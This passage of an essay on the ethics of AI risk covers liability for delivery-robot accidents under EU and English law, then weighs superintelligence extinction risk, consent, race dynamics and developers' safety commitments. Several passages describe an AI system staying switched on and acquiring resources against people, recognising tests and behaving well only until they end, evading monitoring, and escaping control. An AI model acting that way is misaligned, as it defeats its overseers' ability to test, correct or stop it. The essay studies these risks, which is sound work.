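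So compensation doesn't make the unrepaired fleet acceptable, but it can affect whether the repaired one is. Even a company that has done everything it should before an accident treats the victim unfairly if it keeps the profit and leaves her with the loss. Endörfer holds that if compensation is too expensive for those who must provide it, that tends to be a reason to prohibit the activity. A small company that would go bankrupt after one injury should therefore buy insurance before it puts a robot on the pavement.

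### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European law is about to make it easier for bystanders to get compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The new directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. Rules from 1985 still govern older products. An older robot can come under the new rules if an update substantially modifies it, for example by making it more dangerous and changing how it performs in a way its maker's risk assessment didn't foresee.

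Member states must write the directive into national law, and on most points their laws may be neither stricter nor more lenient than the directive. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had done so by June 2026. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that, five days before the deadline, Ireland had not published a draft.

Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. Any individual harmed by a defective product may claim compensation, so bystanders have the same rights as customers. They can claim from the manufacturer of the product or of a defective component and, if that manufacturer is outside the EU, from the importer.

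A company that only operates the robots isn't liable under the directive, unless it made them for its own use or presents itself as their manufacturer. This is odd for bystanders, because the operator decides where and when the robots run. A claim against the operator depends on national law.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and the product's ability to go on learning after its sale. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by saying that the robot learned to do something unexpected, and warnings can't make a dangerous product safe. But the existence of a better product doesn't by itself prove a defect, so a blind resident couldn't win just by pointing to the fix. The listed circumstances include the needs of the product's intended users, and she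 isn't one of them. A court could still consider her needs, since the list isn't exhaustive, but the list would be better if it mentioned people in the machine's path.

Suppose a new robot runs a red light and a passenger breaks her wrist when a bus brakes, as might have happened in Tallinn. She normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. However, the court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

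- The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that it had to hand over.
- The robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary conditions.

Running a red light would probably count as an obvious malfunction. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The European Parliament and Council give machine learning as an example of such technology, and claimants don't have to explain an AI system's inner workings. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions, but it can't reduce what it owes her by pointing out that the bus driver's braking contributed to her fall.

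The directive covers only some kinds of loss:

| Loss | Can a bystander claim for it? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, with costs such as medical bills and lost income | Yes |
| Psychological harm that doctors recognise | Yes |
| Pain and suffering from an injury | If national law allows |
| Damage to property, such as a bicycle | Yes, unless she uses it only for work |
| Lost or corrupted data | Yes, unless she uses the data for work |
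| Money lost without any injury or damage, such as a day's pay missed because a robot blocked the road | No |
| Discrimination or a breach of privacy | Not by itself |
| Exposure to a risk that never leads to harm | No |

The child who ran out from behind the van would probably get no compensation under the directive. The robot braked as hard as any machine could, so it was presumably as safe as anyone could expect and had no defect. Even when a product is defective, the manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product. The directive therefore removes the need to prove fault but leaves victims to bear much of the remaining risk.

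Countries can fill this gap. The European Parliament and Council mention that some already compensate people harmed by medicines that weren't defective, and such schemes remain legal. A similar scheme for robots, funded by the companies, could cover the child.

Another option is to make whoever deploys a system pay for all the harm it does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) warns that this could discourage the use of AI agents altogether if deployers have no practical way to manage or insure the liability. That worry is reasonable for software that acts for thousands of organisations at once, but less convincing for the delivery fleet, whose injuries can be counted and would cost each customer a few euros a year to compensate.

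### Having to prove negligence

Where product liability doesn't apply, a bystander usually has to prove that somebody was at fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to deal with the shortcomings of ordinary liability rules, but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

English law shows how hard it can be to compensate victims. To win a negligence claim, a victim must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused reasonably foreseeable harm. The Law Commission imagines a cleaning robot whose makers tested it rigorously and followed every standard. The robot injures an infant in somebody's home, perhaps because it mistook the infant for rubbish, but nobody can find out why.

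The makers could argue that the injury was unforeseeable because it never happened in an enormous number of tests. That argument might well fail, because even a very small risk can be foreseeable and nobody needs to have foreseen exactly how the injury would happen. Blycha and colleagues argue that an AI agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. But if the makers took all reasonable precautions, they didn't breach their duty, and the infant's family may get nothing.

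Even when somebody was careless, the victim has to find out who. One company may have supplied an AI system's model, another prepared the data and a third built the product, and it is often unclear which of them owed her a duty. If nobody knows why the system acted as it did, she will also struggle to show that a particular company's carelessness caused the harm.

The Law Commission points out that such gaps aren't necessarily flaws in the law, since people often suffer harm that nobody is liable for. This is fair, but replacing people with machines can make a bystander's position worse. If an employed courier carelessly rides into a blind man, the courier's employer has to pay because employers are liable for their employees' negligence. That rule doesn't extend to AI, which isn't a legal person, according to the draft statement described in HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults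 on draft legal statement on liability*. If a robot makes the same mistake, the man has to trace it to a careless human.

Britain has had no-fault product liability since 1987, but the law was written with physical goods in mind. In October 2026 the Law Commission proposed extending it to software and AI, with a presumption of defect where evidence is exceptionally hard to get. It invites responses to *Product liability* until 14 January 2027 and promises final recommendations late that year, so the blind man's claim may not become easier for some time.

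### What money doesn't cover

The child's parents will want to know what happened to her. Van de Poel and Sand argue that we may ask people to account for things outside their control, and this applies here because the company has the robot's logs and the parents don't. Under the directive, the parents could obtain evidence in court if they had a plausible claim, but nobody should have to sue to find out why a robot hit their daughter. The company should tell them without being asked, and admit what it doesn't know. Starship did something like this in public when it named possible causes of the Tallinn crash.

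An apology is more difficult, because it can imply wrongdoing. Endörfer allows that we might owe Jeb an apology, or some other fitting response to his plight, as well as money. A person can take responsibility for what happened without being to blame for it. We would expect the careful driver who hit a pedestrian because the sun was in her eyes to stop, help, and say how sorry she was, and we would think less of her if she said only that it wasn't her fault.

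When a robot causes an accident, nobody was driving, so the company has to choose someone to accept responsibility. It shouldn't be the remote supervisor, who probably couldn't have prevented the accident. A director would be better, because she can promise changes and make sure they happen. She also has to give her name, which the owner of the AI agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh did not do. Her accepting responsibility shouldn't excuse others, as Tesla seemed to want when it cited McGee's acceptance of responsibility in Benavides v. Tesla.

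Some people dismiss a company's apology as public relations, and it often is. Companies worry that victims will use an apology against them in court. If companies had to pay whether or not they were at fault, they would have less to lose by admitting a mistake.

The parents can judge the apology partly by what the company does next. It has to check whether its other robots would have hit the child too, and repair them if it can. The directive doesn't penalize the company for making these repairs, since a later update alone doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective. Perhaps the robots could slow down whenever they pass a parked van. If that proves cheap and effective, the company has to do it from then on, even if nobody could fairly blame it for not thinking of it earlier.

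## Judging risks that fall on everyone

A company whose delivery robot breaks a child's leg can compensate the child, but if an AI system killed everyone, no one would be left to pay or receive compensation. Some researchers and heads of AI companies think this could happen. If they are right, AI systems endanger people who have never used a chatbot, just as delivery robots endanger pedestrians.

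*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) sketches the danger from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, including at gaining power. Developers may be able to build such a system fairly soon, and its goals may be very different from human values unless they succeed in making them fit. Almost any goal would give it reasons to stay switched on and acquire resources, so it could come into conflict with us and win. Häggström takes this danger as his premise and doesn't defend it at length. He notes that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25% in 2023.

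Several of the standards that work for robots fail when a superintelligence could kill everyone. Nobody could compensate the victims, and a company couldn't withdraw a system that had escaped its control. No human does the same work as a superintelligence, so there is no human safety record to compare with its own. A record without catastrophes would also be very weak evidence of safety, because nobody would survive a catastrophe to record it. Even if 35 equally risky models had been released without a catastrophe, the rule of three would exclude only risks above about 9% per release. But we can still weigh harms against benefits and ask what each person could accept.

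### The taxi and the opening bridge

Häggström asks us to imagine riding in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to open for a ship, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. For someone with 40 years left, a 1% chance of death reduces life expectancy by nearly five months.

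Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release the model GPT-5 in August 2025. He thinks Altman had more reason for restraint, because nobody had a reliable estimate of the odds for GPT-5, eight billion lives were at risk instead of four, and the driver, unlike Altman, had asked the people he was putting at risk. The number of lives is a weaker reason than Häggström suggests, because the benefits can also grow with the number of people affected, and a good model could give each user far more than five minutes.

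No catastrophe followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5, but that does not justify the decision, just as surviving Russian roulette does not justify playing it. Häggström cites the first nuclear test, in 1945, as a precedent. Physicists had investigated whether it might ignite the atmosphere and thought this very unlikely. The test went ahead even though their report still called further work "highly desirable".

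How small would the risk have to be? Häggström wouldn't object to a probability of 10^-30, since merely crossing a street probably carries a greater chance of setting off a global catastrophe. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000

which seems a terrible price for one product. But he won't call the risk forbidden on this basis alone, because decision theorists still disagree about whether it makes sense to multiply a tiny probability by a vast loss.

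An expected loss of 8,000 lives is also less damning than it looks. At HSE's value of £1 million for preventing a death, it comes to £8 billion, or £1 for each person alive. A popular AI model could easily be worth more than that. However, this calculation treats extinction as equivalent to 8,000 separate deaths, which would leave the rest of the world intact. Häggström mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that 10^16 people could live in the future, which would raise the expected loss to 10 billion lives. He considers this an impractical detour when AI may kill people who are alive now. Setting future people aside is probably good advice for persuading people, but it leaves out much of what makes extinction worse than other disasters.

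Häggström thinks the risk he has in mind is well into double-digit percentages, so we can judge it without settling how to treat tiny probabilities. At 10%, the expected toll is 800 million people.

### Aaronson's 2% limit

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI. His own is 2%, which amounts to 160 million expected deaths. According to Häggström, Aaronson argues that many other things threaten to wipe us out, and that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth this risk.

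Aaronson's figure is for continued AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying it to each new model, because if 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new version of Claude or Gemini. The chance of surviving 35 such releases is

0.98^35 ≈ 0.49

so extinction would then be slightly more likely than survival. To keep the total risk from 35 releases to 2%, developers would have to keep each one below about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700.

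This calculation assumes that the risk from each release is independent of the others. If the doubt is whether today's methods of controlling AI work at all, then surviving the first few releases is some evidence that they do, and the total risk grows more slowly. But each new model may be capable of things that the last one wasn't, so the safety of earlier releases is weak evidence about later ones.

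Somebody would also have to track the total risk. If three developers each allowed themselves a 2% overall risk of causing extinction, the public would face a risk of nearly 6%, even though each company had kept within its limit, like the ten teams whose small compromises added up to two injuries a year. A limit on extinction risk therefore has to cover the whole industry and all future releases, not only the next one.

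Häggström says only that the limit on acceptable risk is far above 10^-30 and far below the current risk. He thinks developers should have to show the risk is small before they release a model, but he doubts that their present tests can do this. A model that recognises a test could behave well until the test is over, and testing a model that is dangerously good at manipulating people already exposes the testers to that danger.

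### Who could consent

Aaronson may accept a 2% risk for himself, but he can't accept it on anyone else's behalf. Giving everyone a veto wouldn't work any better for the world than for the invented city. Häggström admits that such a rule would prohibit every project that affects many people and halt technological progress.

Häggström asks for democratic consent, which would require elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaign and voters who understood it. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Even if AI didn't kill anybody, he argues, it would transform work and society so thoroughly that going ahead without people's consent seems unjust.

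There are good objections to this proposal. Hansson, whom Häggström cites, holds that informed consent requires a veto, because without one individuals can't opt out. People who lose a vote about robots could at least move to another city, but moving wouldn't protect them from superintelligence. No world election exists in which to hold such a vote. An American election would leave out more than nine in ten of the people at risk, and children couldn't vote in any election. Voters also wouldn't know what they were agreeing to, since nobody can tell them how large the risk is.

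So a majority's approval wouldn't by itself make a large risk acceptable. These objections are reasons to want more than a vote, and they don't justify a company going ahead without asking anyone. National votes and an international agreement would at least give people outside the companies a chance to refuse.

In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever similarly said that the public should democratically set the limits of such systems, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. In November 2026, Altman wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The post doesn't explain how society would decide.

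### What waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might be able to cure. They haven't consented to a delay either. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and compares humanity to a heart patient who might die during surgery but will die without it.

Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of some 1,400 years. Suppose that launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

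(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%.

An average again hides differences between people. If an early launch offered 20 extra years of life, a patient with two years left would break even at a 91% risk, and a young woman with 60 years left at 25%. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch. He thinks giving priority to the worst off would therefore favour moving faster.

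Since safety research may reduce the risk, he also asks how long to wait. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate now, *m₁* the rate after a successful launch and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk. His formula implies that waiting lengthens lives on average until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If research cuts the risk that a launch kills everyone by 10% a year, delay stops saving lives on balance once the risk falls to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would save about 2% of humanity, but about 2% who would have survived an immediate launch would die during that year. With a starting risk of 20%, the best delay is only eight months.

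This result depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom sets it at 2.5% a year because, at that constant rate, people would live an average of 40 more years. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the population a year. The rate will rise as people age, so a constant 2.5% greatly exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. With the real rate, the risk at which to launch falls to about 6%, or somewhat more after allowing for ageing, and the best delay grows from eight months to around a decade. Deaths during a delay are still a reason to launch sooner, but they justify much less haste than the simple model suggests.

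In Bostrom's more elaborate models, the best policy is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the system to study.

Relying on average life expectancy also raises a moral problem. In a footnote, Bostrom lets the probability of doom stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. His inequality therefore also favours killing 96% of people for certain if the other 4% live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that. If a lottery chose the victims, the policy would improve everyone's prospects, so an ex ante contractualist may have trouble explaining what is wrong with it. This is another reason to count what happens to the people who lose, as well as their prospects beforehand.

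In his reply, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and says nothing about consent. Consent matters to the comparison with surgery because a surgeon asks the patient first, and one patient's agreement doesn't cover everyone else in the hospital. Häggström also thinks the average person would find it crazy to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000.

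Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believes the opposite, that people now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Neither offers a survey, and the answer probably depends on the size of the risk. Decker goes further and describes extinction as merely a rearrangement of deaths that were going to happen anyway. That can't be right, because the delivery company could also say that anyone its robots killed would have died eventually.

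Bostrom is more cautious than some of his critics suggest. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In an online reply to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he wouldn't argue that it is correct to consider only existing people. Häggström calls this kind of caveat a deniability clause, which seems a little harsh, since the restriction is in the paper's subtitle. But anyone who cites the 97% figure as an acceptable risk ignores those caveats.

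### If a careful developer stops

A developer who accepts all this might still keep going because it expects somebody worse to take its place. Bostrom lists a shift of work to "less scrupulous actors" among the ways a pause could backfire. Suppose a careful company's superintelligence would have a 5% chance of killing everyone and its rival's would have a 10% chance. If the careful company is ahead and drops out, the rival gets there first and the risk to the public doubles.

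The argument is sound when those assumptions hold, but companies have an obvious interest in believing them. Häggström describes how OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and how the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. Each new company could think of itself as the careful one while adding another competitor to the race. If competition makes the careful company cut corners until its system is as dangerous as its rival's, staying in the race doesn't make anyone safer.

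American companies and policymakers also fear losing the lead to China, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this fear is exaggerated. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. Slower American progress would give them less to copy. The forecast has many uncertain parts, but it undermines the assumption that China would continue at the same speed.

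If every developer would stop as long as the others did too, their fear of being replaced by rivals is a reason to seek a common limit. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington in July 2026 to create international tools for slowing development if AI starts to escape human control. A company that says only its rivals prevent it from stopping should at least support such efforts.

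### What developers have committed to

Many developers publish safety frameworks for managing dangerous models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers specify in advance which capabilities, such as the ability to help people with basic training make biological weapons, would pose "intolerable levels of risk" without enough safeguards. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, graded models from "Low" to "Critical" in four areas, including cybersecurity and the ability to act autonomously. These grades are based on what a model can do and don't specify a tolerable probability of catastrophe, so a reader can't tell whether a risk becomes "intolerable" at 1% or at one in a million.

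On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed evolving, industry-wide limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first test would be whether they can reliably monitor what a model does. In September OpenAI had temporarily stopped training its strongest models to work on safety and security, and it says this put it at a disadvantage to its rivals, NDTV Profit reported.

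They also wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Any attempt to build superintelligence carries some chance of losing control, and they don't say how large a chance they would accept, though their statement, taken literally, might seem to allow none. The word "adequate" has the same problem as "acceptable" in the AI Act, since what counts as either depends on who judges it.

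For the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in limits based on pretraining loss, which expresses the same thing as perplexity. Developers can make a model much more capable through later training without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on the reply, gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with capability scored on an index that Anthropic uses:

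| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure, and that such a limit might push them towards later training that can teach models bad goals. He would combine capability tests with checks on whether models can evade monitoring, outside auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor. He says we must not let AI improve itself without human oversight, but he doesn't give an acceptable probability of failure either.

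Amodei doesn't give a figure either. In an essay quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small", though never precisely zero. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the postponement, because only the company knows the original date and decides when its safety work is finished.

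Outside auditors could help judge these risks. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The evaluators could confirm that the company keeps its promises, but that wouldn't settle how much danger they should allow.

None of these commitments specifies how much risk developers may impose on the public. Developers have a partial excuse, because they can test whether a model helps with weapons but can't measure a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction. A limit on capabilities may be the best rule they can follow. But someone has to decide how strict the limit should be, and that requires at least a rough view of how much risk is tolerable. A public authority could set a maximum for the whole industry. Developers would then have to make the case to independent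 auditors that their thresholds keep the total risk below it, and stop if they couldn't.
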